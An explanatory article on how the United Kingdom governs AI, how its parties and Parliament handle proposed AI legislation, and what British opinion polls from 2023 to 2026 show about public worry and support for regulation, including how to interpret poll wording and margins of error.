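# Public opinion and party positions on AI regulation in the United Kingdom

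## How AI is governed in Britain, and how opinion on it is measured

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence. Regulators that Parliament set up for banking, medicine, broadcasting and other fields deal with AI within those fields, and a government institute tests the most powerful models with the agreement of the companies that build them. Labour won the 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the biggest developers, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a dedicated bill. Since 2023 pollsters have asked the British public whether it worries about AI and wants stricter rules.

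### Models, regulators and the AI Security Institute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*, a trade-press report, describes frontier models as ones that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so the same model may draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question. The models that count as frontier change as new ones come out, and a law on frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers.

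Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Bills and polls define it differently, and the news site Forkast, citing *Science*, reported that experts have no agreed definition. Two polls about "superintelligence" may therefore measure opinion on different things.

Since 2023, British governments have preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, with existing regulators overseeing it in their own sectors. The Conservatives set out this approach in a 2023 white paper (a formal statement of policy), and Labour has kept it for most AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators" and pointed to data protection, competition and equality law as rules that already apply.

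If a bank uses an AI model to answer customers' questions about loans and the model gives bad advice, the bank is accountable much as it would be if a clerk had given the advice. It answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. But the bank probably did not build the model. It pays a developer, which sells access to the same model to hospitals, recruiters and law firms. The developer must obey general law, but no official body is responsible for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Binding regulation of frontier AI would fill that gap by giving developers enforceable legal duties. At present they make voluntary commitments, which they can drop.

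The AI Security Institute (AISI) works on the AI model itself but does not have a regulator's powers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 26 October 2023. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), described it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* as a more permanent form of an existing government taskforce. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute and was renamed on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*.

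*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the institute's founding document, listed four areas for early tests: help a model might give criminals or weapon-makers, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of it. Under the same document, the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. By December 2025, AISI was testing leading models before and after release and working with developers to strengthen safeguards (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), but a company could still release a model despite unfavourable findings.

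### Three governments and the present House of Commons

Britain has had three prime ministers since 2023. Rishi Sunak led a Conservative government until July 2024. Keir Starmer then led a Labour government until 20 July 2026. He had announced his resignation as party leader on 22 June (Xinhua, *Labour retains former PM's seat in London by-election*, 2026). Andy Burnham, also Labour, has been prime minister since.

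The change in July 2026 also moved responsibility for AI within government. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026) reported that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology no longer existed. It also reported that Narayan remained AI minister and would now attend cabinet and work across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

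The House of Commons has 650 members (MPs), each elected by one constituency. The table lists the main parties in Great Britain and the number of seats each held on 2 November 2026.

| Party | Leader | Share of UK vote, 2024 | Seats won, 2024 | Seats, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Andy Burnham | 33.7% | 411 | 404 |
| Conservative | Kemi Badenoch | 23.7% | 121 | 118 |
| Liberal Democrats | Ed Davey | 12.2% | 72 | 71 |
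| Reform UK | Nigel Farage | 14.3% | 5 | 8 |
| Scottish National Party | John Swinney | 2.5% | 9 | 8 |
| Green Party of England and Wales | Zack Polanski | 6.4% | 4 | 5 |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | Rhun ap Iorwerth | 0.7% | 4 | 4 |

Northern Irish parties hold 16 of the other 32 seats. The rest belong to the Speaker, Your Party (a new left-wing party with two MPs), Restore Britain (a new far-right party with one), the four-member Independent Alliance and eight other independents. UK Parliament's *State of the parties* counts MPs as independents if their party has suspended or expelled them, as well as those who won as independents.

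A party's share of seats can differ widely from its share of the vote, because only the candidate who comes first in a constituency wins a seat. Labour won 63% of the seats with about a third of the vote, while Reform UK won five seats with one vote in seven. How the Commons divides on AI is therefore a poor guide to what Reform or Green voters think about it. Polanski is not an MP. He stood in the October 2026 by-election for Starmer's old seat and lost to Labour by 12,292 votes to 8,928, according to Xinhua. The next general election must be held by 15 August 2029, and Burnham has said he will not call it before that year.

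### How a promise becomes law

A party that wants to change the law usually begins with its manifesto, the list of promises it publishes before a general election. Courts will not enforce a manifesto, but by convention the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. This convention covered Labour's 2024 pledge on frontier developers, which *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Joe Jones, 2026) quotes in full.

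The government lists the bills it plans in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads at the opening of each session of Parliament. Ministers can later drop a listed bill or introduce one that wasn't listed. A session often lasts about a year, but the first one after the 2024 election ran from July 2024 to the end of April 2026, so this Parliament has had only two King's Speeches, in July 2024 and on 13 May 2026.

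A government bill goes through the same stages in each House. First reading is a formality without debate. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle and vote on it, and a defeat there normally ends the bill. A committee then examines the text clause by clause, the House considers further amendments at report stage, and third reading is the final vote. Once both Houses agree on the text, the King gives royal assent and the bill becomes an Act. During the committee and report stages, an MP or peer can try to add a clause on AI to a bill about something else.

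A government with a large majority rarely loses votes in the Commons. The Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?* explains that the Speaker and three deputies do not vote, and the seven MPs of Sinn Féin, an Irish republican party, do not take their seats. That leaves 639 voting MPs, so 320 votes guarantee a majority. In August 2026 Labour had 403 voting MPs against 236 others, a working majority of 167, which was unchanged in early November. Defeating the government would take 84 Labour rebels voting with every opposition and independent MP. The Institute puts the number of rebels at 83, but on its own figures that would leave the government one vote ahead. Ministers also control most of the Commons timetable. With a majority this large, a lack of Commons votes is seldom the reason a promised bill fails to appear.

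### Bills and reports from outside government

MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but nearly all fail. According to the Institute for Government, members introduced 2,516 between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them, about 4%, became law. Only 698 had a second reading debate scheduled in the House where they began.

Lack of time is the main obstacle for private members' bills. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for them, or about 65 hours according to the Hansard Society (2022), a research charity that studies Parliament. A draw early in the session, called the ballot, picks 20 MPs, whose bills have priority on the first seven of those Fridays. Three-quarters of the successful bills came from the ballot.

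An MP who is not drawn in the ballot can use the ten-minute rule. The MP makes the case for a new bill in a speech of up to ten minutes, one opponent may reply, and the House decides whether to allow the bill to be introduced. If the House agrees, the bill gets only a first reading, then waits behind the ballot bills for debating time on a Friday. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) notes that an MP who mainly wants publicity may never have the text printed, and an unprinted bill cannot go further. Only five ten-minute rule bills became law between 2010 and 2024.

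Opponents can also block a bill without voting on it. If they are still speaking when the Friday sitting ends, the bill loses its place in the schedule. Supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs back them, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. Alan Campbell (2016), in *Frustrations of getting bills made into law*, complained that government backbenchers talked bills out or voted them down. He described one exception, the "handout" bill, which ministers give to a cooperative backbencher and then help to pass. Campbell was an opposition MP when he wrote this and is now Leader of the House of Commons, the minister who arranges the government's business there.

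Private members' bills meet less obstruction in the House of Lords, where peers generally do not talk out one another's bills, according to the Hansard Society. But a bill that passes the Lords still needs time in the Commons, and only five private members' bills that began in the Lords became law between 2010 and 2024. Parliament did pass a wave of social reforms through private members' bills in the 1960s, and a minister may still have to state a public position on a bill that has no prospect of passing. An MP's bill on AI, though, is much better evidence of what that MP wants than of what the law will soon be.

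Select committees also put pressure on ministers. These cross-party groups of MPs or peers examine an area of policy, take evidence in public and publish reports, which the government must answer. In the Commons, their membership reflects the balance between the parties, and the Institute for Government counts the ability to reach agreement across party lines among their strengths. The government's own MPs may therefore put their names to a report that criticises it. Ministers also account to committees for their actions. Donelan, for example, addressed her 2023 letter about the new institute to the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. But select committees cannot pass laws, and the government can reject their recommendations in its reply.

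### How polls work, and how far to trust them

Pollsters question one or two thousand people and use their answers to estimate what tens of millions think. The accuracy of the estimate depends first on how they recruited the respondents.

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Most British political polls instead use opt-in online panels, where the pollster picks a mix of volunteers that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. This is quicker and much cheaper, but people who sign up for online surveys may differ from those who never would, which could matter for questions about technology.

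Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a poll that used the random method. Verian, a polling company, keeps a panel open only to people living at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's database. In December 2025 it invited 5,803 panel members to take a survey about AI, and about one in four (1,427) replied. Even a poll that starts from a random draw therefore includes only people who chose to answer. Like many polls, this one covered Great Britain but not Northern Ireland.

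Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers for more than one and others' for less. Only 46 men aged 18 to 24 answered Verian's survey, where a representative sample would have had 77, so each of them counted for about 1.7 people. The survey also had too few people who had not voted in 2024, who made up 27% of respondents before weighting and 46% after, and too many Labour voters, who fell from 29% to 19%. Weighting can correct only for differences that the pollster measures. For example, if the young men who answer surveys are keener on AI than other young men, counting each of them 1.7 times makes the error worse.

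The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a share *p* of people giving some answer, in a sample of *n* people, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. It is multiplied by 1.96 because about 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. In a poll of 2,000 people in which half say yes, *n* = 2,000 and *p* = 0.5. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125. The square root of that is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.022, a margin of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. The margin is largest when *p* = 0.5. With the same sample size and *p* = 0.1, it is 1.3 points.

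Because *n* is under a square root in the formula, a pollster must interview four times as many people to halve the margin. Estimates for small groups within a poll are therefore less precise. Verian's survey had 103 respondents aged 18 to 24, and the formula gives a margin of nearly 10 points for them, compared with 2.6 for the whole sample. Comparisons over time are also uncertain because both polls have sampling error. Between two random samples of 2,000, a change of less than about 3 points could easily be chance.

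The formula is valid only for random samples. Pollsters who use opt-in panels often quote the margin it gives anyway, but that margin is better read as a minimum because the formula doesn't account for who volunteers. Weighting also widens the true margin. By a standard rule of thumb, Verian's 1,427 interviews, after weighting for past vote alone, are about as precise as 1,200 unweighted ones, with a margin of 2.8 points.

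Apart from sampling error, the wording of a question or the choice of whom to count can move a result by far more than two points. One in ten of Verian's respondents had not heard of any of the AI tools it named, and Verian included them in its percentages. Leaving them out would turn a 40% result into 44%.

A large majority of voters can support a rule without caring much about it. Pollsters use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. They usually measure it by asking people to name or pick the most important issues facing the country. Someone can tell one pollster that the government should regulate AI strictly, then leave AI off the list when another asks what will decide their vote.

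## How worried the public is about AI

The British public has grown more negative about AI since 2023. People most often report worrying about fake information, misuse of their personal data and lost jobs. Most also tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, though far fewer put it among the most likely causes of human extinction.

### The trend since 2023

The polling company YouGov surveyed Britons in November 2023, in the week Rishi Sunak's government hosted an international summit on AI safety. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 35% were pessimistic about the impact of AI, 35% were neutral and 16% were optimistic. These figures had hardly changed since May. About half of Britons said they had little or no understanding of what AI is.

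The best evidence of change since then comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the official statistics agency. It asks adults in Great Britain whether AI has more benefits than risks, more risks than benefits, or equal benefits and risks. The share who chose more risks was 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, but had risen to 38% by June 2026. In the June 2026 survey, 43% thought the two were equal and 13% saw more benefits.

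ONS picks its sample at random from people who have completed its earlier surveys, and 3,510 of them answered between 3 and 28 June 2026. The margin of error is roughly 1.6 points, or a little more after weighting, so chance cannot explain a rise of 13 points. ONS shows people a definition of AI before the questions and has edited it over the years. For example, the 2026 version mentions self-driving vehicles, which the August 2024 version left out. An edit like that might shift a few answers, but it is unlikely to have raised the total by half.

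ONS also asked whether AI "will benefit" the respondent personally. The share who disagreed rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed barely changed, from 38% to 36%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. ONS does not follow the same individuals, so some people may have switched in each direction, but on balance the new critics seem to have come from the undecided. "Don't know" answers to the question on risks and benefits also fell, from 12% to 5%.

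In a shorter series from two universities, the share of people who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). The later figure comes from a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, conducted from 12 to 15 June and published in *AI: the growing UK pushback* by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues. If the earlier sample was about as large, the four-point rise is only just larger than chance would plausibly explain.

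Deltapoll and ONS interviewed people in the same month, but Deltapoll found that 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, while ONS found 38%. The answer options probably account for most of the gap. In Deltapoll's results, 86% saw either more risks or more benefits, leaving at most 14% in between, whereas four in ten ONS respondents chose the middle answer. Quoting the ONS figure for 2023 and the Deltapoll figure for 2026 as a trend would be a mistake because it would double the apparent rise.

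Ipsos, another polling company, runs two international surveys that repeat questions in Britain. Ipsos' *The British reserve* covers attitudes to products and services that use AI. On 11 September, Ipsos (2026) released early results from a broader survey of social trends. The table includes figures from both alongside the others. In the fourth and fifth rows, a lower number means the public is more negative.

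| Pollster | Share of respondents who say that | Earlier readings | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | AI has more risks than benefits | 26% (Nov 2023), 25% (Aug 2024) | 38% |
| ONS | AI will not benefit them | 14% (Nov 2023), 20% (Aug 2025) | 27% |
| Deltapoll, for Devlin and colleagues | AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (Oct 2023) | 52% |
| Ipsos | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% |
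| Ipsos | AI is having a positive impact on the world | 42% (2025) | 35% |
| Ipsos | They fear that technological progress is "destroying our lives" | 55% (2025) | 62% |

All six series moved in the same direction. The last is about technology in general, and its 2026 figure is the highest since Ipsos first asked the question in 1997. None of the six measures worry directly, and none has data from after mid-September 2026. When Ipsos asked about feelings, 62% of Britons said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries surveyed. 29% were excited by them, down eight points from 2025.

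Women are more negative about AI than men. In the June 2026 ONS survey, 42% of women and 34% of men saw more risks than benefits. Age made no difference to that answer, although people under 50 were much more likely than older people to expect some personal benefit.

### Fear of catastrophe

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons what is most likely to make the human race extinct, letting them choose up to three causes. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. It rose to 17% in the next poll, in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). That poll followed the release of ChatGPT and a public statement in which senior AI figures ranked the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

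AI was the only possible cause of human extinction to gain ground in those 15 months, but it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The share of people who thought extinction likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten, so the publicity seems to have changed what people thought might end humanity more than how soon they expected it. In the same poll, 64% wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year before. This is weak evidence of particular alarm about AI, since 62% wanted plans for meteorites.

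YouGov found a much higher figure in December 2025, when 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This included 29% who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the total differs because of rounding). Another 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. YouGov surveyed two online samples that month, 1,287 UK adults on 4 December about AI in general and 1,187 on 8 December about AI that takes actions. It did not publish the exact wording of the question about the threat to humanity with its results.

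On a four-point scale like this, with two grades of concern, two of unconcern and no middle option, "concerned" can mean very little. Someone who has never thought about the subject, and who finds the idea neither terrifying nor silly, may well choose "somewhat concerned". The headline figure then counts that person together with someone who lies awake worrying about it. The pollster also raises the danger before the respondent can, and it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen. Respondents don't have to choose between concerns either, so someone who is concerned about AI can be just as concerned about pandemics, floods and the price of food.

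The share of people counted as worried about AI falls when pollsters use stricter measures. Counting only the "very concerned" reduces 75% to 29%. The 17% figure from 2023 came from making people choose three causes of extinction. In an even stricter test for *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities gave people no list and asked them to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters (10%).

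These figures come from different years and different questions, so the difference between 17% and 9% does not mean that fear fell between 2023 and 2024. A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of unaided, and that alone could explain the gap. The lower figures do show that AI was not the first threat to humanity that came to mind for most people. YouGov found much the same in November 2023, when it asked what people thought of first when AI came up. 18% thought of risks to human survival, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

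In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a one-question poll dated 10 September, YouGov asked whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question is about what people believe rather than how they feel, which avoids the vagueness of "concerned", but "realistic" is also vague. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably call it realistic, and so could someone who thinks it nearly certain. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask for a probability, or make people weigh AI against other dangers as the extinction series does.

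### The warnings of September 2026

YouGov asked the public that question during a run of warnings from the AI industry. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). All four led companies racing to build the most powerful models, so their warnings were hard to dismiss as complaints from outsiders.

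News coverage soon linked the warnings to public opinion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported an American poll on 16 September in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings on the public's mood as a follow-up to that week's warnings. Readers could easily conclude that the warnings had made the public more worried.

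Worry about AI was rising well before Amodei's call, so the warnings probably explain little of the increase. ONS had already recorded the 13-point rise when it finished its interviews in June, more than two months before the warnings. Ipsos's early results, released on 11 September, showed that the share of people who disagreed that AI is good for the world had risen eight points in a year. Those results come from a large international survey, so the interviews almost certainly took place before the warnings too.

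It is harder to tell whether worry then rose faster. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. But disliking a company is different from fearing its product, and Britons already distrusted these firms. In November 2023, only 18% expected technology companies to develop AI responsibly. To isolate the effect of the warnings, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in late August and late September, then checked whether the change was larger than the existing trend predicted.

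### Jobs, unrest and fake information

People worried about jobs early on, even when they felt fairly positive about AI. In 2024 the research firm Public First, working with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, surveyed over 2,000 UK adults. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reported that people's most common feeling about AI was curiosity and that more expected it to improve the economy than to harm it. But two-thirds of respondents thought it likely to increase unemployment.

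The most detailed recent study is King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April 2026. 28% of respondents said they were very worried about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI" and 41% said they were somewhat worried, a total of 69%, but the scale has the same weakness as YouGov's.

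King's also made people choose between opposing statements, which is a stricter test. Some 57% chose the statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Only 17% thought it would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 26% did not know. On this evidence, most people are pessimistic about jobs, even if the 69% figure is set aside.

The finding that drew the headlines was that 22% of people, choosing between three forecasts, picked the one in which AI eliminates jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest. Another 31% expected job losses too slow to cause unrest, 16% expected new jobs to appear in time, and 31% did not know. University students, whom Opinium surveyed separately, were more pessimistic, with 34% expecting unrest. The 22% figure is high for such a drastic forecast, but the researchers introduced the idea of unrest by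 including it in the list.

People worry less about AI's effects on themselves than on others. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 55% of workers were not worried that AI would replace them in their own job, while 38% were, including 16% who were very worried. Among graduates, 45% were worried, compared with 34% of other workers. Similarly, 60% of respondents thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, while 27% thought it had damaged their own.

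The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, found a similar split a year earlier. In its survey of 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025, reported in *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), 39% saw AI as more of a risk for the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity, but opinion was finely balanced on what AI meant for people personally. The institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, which makes its results that are unfavourable to AI more persuasive. Ipsos did the interviews on its KnowledgePanel, which it recruits from randomly chosen addresses, so the figures deserve more trust than those of a typical online poll.

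Concern about losing work to AI varies widely by age. In the ONS survey of June 2026, about one in three adults thought that AI could put their job at risk, as the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* noted. The share was nearly half among people under 50, 24% among those aged 50 to 69, and 4% among those over 70, most of whom do not work.

More people chose other harms from the ONS's list of ways AI could affect their lives for the worse. The most common choice, at 81%, was difficulty in telling whether news or information is fake. Use of their personal data without consent came next at 77%, followed by a higher chance of being a victim of cybercrime at 63%. Only 7% expected no harm. Respondents could choose as many harms as they liked, and choosing one does not necessarily mean they felt strongly about it.

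Verian's random-sample poll of December 2025 is a better measure of how strongly people feel about false information. It offered a middle answer, "neither concerned nor unconcerned", so nobody had to claim a concern they did not have. Even so, 46% were very concerned about the use of AI to spread misinformation, and 28% were fairly concerned. Fewer were very concerned about companies replacing workers with AI (38%) or AI replacing human judgment in critical decisions (40%). In the same month, only 29% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about a threat to humanity. The samples and scales differ, but more people probably feel strongly about AI misinformation than about AI threatening humanity.

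People's views on "AI" in general may also be a poor guide to their views on a particular use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute therefore asked about specific uses, such as predicting cancer risk and policing, in a survey that NatCen ran in autumn 2024.

### Worry and use

People who worry about AI still use it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026, estimated that half the population uses AI weekly. Official figures make that plausible. The former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 adults at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. Of all the adults surveyed, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

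The Tony Blair Institute found in 2025 that 26% of people who used AI weekly saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who didn't use it. Frequent users were still more positive when the researchers accounted for other characteristics such as age. But the survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot show whether using AI makes people more positive, and so whether worry would fade as use spread. People who already liked AI were probably quicker to take it up, and the institute describes trust and use as reinforcing each other.

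National figures since then give little sign that people worry less about AI as they become more familiar with it. The ONS readings worsened while AI tools spread. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, 24% of people said their trust in AI had fallen over the past year and 20% said it had grown. Devlin and colleagues found that Gen Z, the youngest adults, used AI more regularly than older generations but were more likely to see more risks than benefits and to limit their own use. This does not strictly contradict the Tony Blair Institute's finding, because keen users can be more positive about AI than others their age even if their generation as a whole is uneasy.

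In the same Deltapoll survey, 42% of people said they deliberately limit how much they use AI. This is a stronger sign of unease than a rating on a scale, because it means giving up something convenient, although it still relies on self-reports. Their motives were mixed, with concern about data privacy, security and compliance the most common (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%).

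About 70% of Deltapoll's respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. In the King's survey of April 2026, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 43% said they would use AI in the future.

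## What rules the public says it wants

Most Britons tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI. Support ranges from under 60% to about 90%, depending largely on how the pollster words the question. Support is highest for letting a regulator stop a harmful product. A smaller majority would stop companies from building AI that is smarter than humans. Few people trust AI companies to police themselves or the government to control AI.

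### Would a law make people more comfortable?

One widely quoted figure, 72%, comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, produced the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. NatCen, a social research organisation, interviewed 3,513 UK adults from its randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Of the panel members invited, 62% took part, compared with one in four people for Verian's survey. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, paid for the programme that included the survey.

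The researchers asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them tick as many answers as they liked. The most common answer was laws and regulations (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against an AI system's decisions (65%) and information about how AI had reached a decision (61%).

The 72% figure could overstate or understate support for legislation, because finding a law reassuring is different from favouring it. Someone may find the idea of a law reassuring and still oppose it if it makes useful tools more expensive or delays them. Others may leave the box unticked because they are already comfortable with AI, or because they fear it so much that no law would reassure them, and this last group may want the strictest rules of all.

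Others dropped this distinction when they repeated the figure. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* says that 72% "support laws regulating AI use", and Computer Weekly did the same in its headline, *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute had earlier dropped the distinction themselves in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), their report on the first round of the survey, which introduced the answers to this question by stating that most people in Britain support regulation of AI.

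In that first round, in November 2022, 62% of over 4,000 adults ticked laws and regulations. With samples this large, chance would plausibly explain a change of only 2 or 3 points, so the ten-point rise is probably real. But the second round added Northern Ireland and recruited extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. Weighting should correct for the extra recruits, though the Ada Lovelace Institute still calls comparisons between the rounds indicative rather than conclusive. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation on both rounds, credits a grant from the Alan Turing Institute and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, another public funder.

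### Powers for a regulator

The 2024 survey also asked about specific powers that a bill could include. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to be able to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm. The other powers were monitoring risks, setting safety standards and getting safety information from developers. AISI already gets such information, but only when developers agree to share it.

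People wanted AI companies to share responsibility with regulators. When asked who should be most responsible for making sure people use AI safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. Adults under 45 favoured companies over regulators, and those over 55 did the reverse.

In December 2025, the institute published a new poll of 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% said independent regulation was important and 1% said it was not at all important. It also reports that 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use and distribution of tools found to cause harm, 85% wanted them to be able to remove harmful tools from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Parker, an associate director of the institute, uses the results to argue that AI should be "safe before sale", so the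 poll's sponsor had a position on the issue.

CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* described the first result as 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, but that question asked only whether independent regulation was important, which is easy to agree with. The support for enforcement comes from separate questions on halting, removing and testing products.

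These questions were about AI tools in general, but Labour's 2024 pledge was about the few companies building the most powerful models. A government could meet much of the demand for safe AI products by giving existing regulators more money and powers to oversee AI where it is used. Strong support for regulating "AI" is therefore only indirect evidence of support for the pledge.

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a survey of 2,911 UK adults that YouGov carried out in December 2025 for Diffusion, a research organisation run by Daniel Stone. Philanthropic money paid for the work, and Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* web page names the Minderoo Foundation as its partner. Respondents chose between two statements. The first was that the government should be able to inspect big technology companies' AI systems and stop any that are too risky. The second was that Britain should trust leading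 AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy does not slow innovation. Respondents preferred the first by 78% to 10%, with 11% unsure, and 44% of all respondents preferred it strongly.

Even this question left out a serious alternative. A minister defending the present system would point to existing law, AISI's testing and regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority, rather than simply ask the public to trust AI companies. Stone's result shows that few people want voluntary safety management alone, but it is still unclear how many would prefer a new law on frontier AI to stronger versions of the existing arrangements.

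### Trust in companies and in government

Distrust of AI companies helps explain why people want someone else to check the companies' work. In Ada's late 2025 poll, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. YouGov asked in the summer of 2026 what rules should be in place to prevent "rogue AI", meaning AI that escapes human control. Only 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes, while 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their systems cause.

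YouGov also asked about trust after the industry's warnings of September 2026. In one question from YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 25 September, people rated their confidence in AI companies' ability to "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". The question is narrower than Hale's headline about distrust of AI companies suggests, and it combines two abilities. A respondent could believe that a company controls its model well in ordinary use but doubt that it can keep determined criminals from misusing it. The answers are also weak evidence of whether respondents think AI companies are honest.

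YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain view AI companies negatively, but that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

Few people trust the government to regulate AI effectively either. In YouGov's November 2023 survey, 18% expected technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14% were confident that present and future UK governments could regulate it effectively. Two years later, Stone found that 18% had at least some trust in the government to control AI, while 48% had none. Fear of industry influence may be part of the reason. According to Parker, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

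Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* both review polling in Britain and the United States, and report that people support regulation but have little trust in those who would carry it out. Stone interprets this as a demand for politicians who will act independently of the industry. One member of his focus groups, a policy researcher, argued that only a government can make rules, so people must insist that it become capable of making them. This would explain why so many people want an independent regulator. Low trust may also make it politically easier for a government to do nothing, because voters who never expected it to control AI have less reason to feel let down.

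### Slowing or banning superintelligence

The best-known British figures on a ban come from two YouGov polls paid for by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The first took place in October 2023, two weeks before Sunak's AI safety summit, and the second, in January 2025, had a sample of 2,344 UK adults. YouGov chose and weighted the samples, but a client has a say in what a pollster asks and which results to publicise.

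ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 60% of respondents thought public policy should prevent AI from ever acquiring superhuman capabilities, and 60% backed an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. A majority of each main party's voters supported the treaty. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reported that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities, so people who support this ban would presumably also support a ban on superintelligence.

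More people want to prevent the rapid development of superhuman AI than want to prevent its development altogether. In 2023, 74% agreed that public policy should aim to stop AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, and in 2025, 73% favoured halting the *quick* development of superintelligence. Both figures are 13 or 14 points higher than support for outright prevention. In December 2025, Stone found that 65% said AI was advancing too fast, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow.

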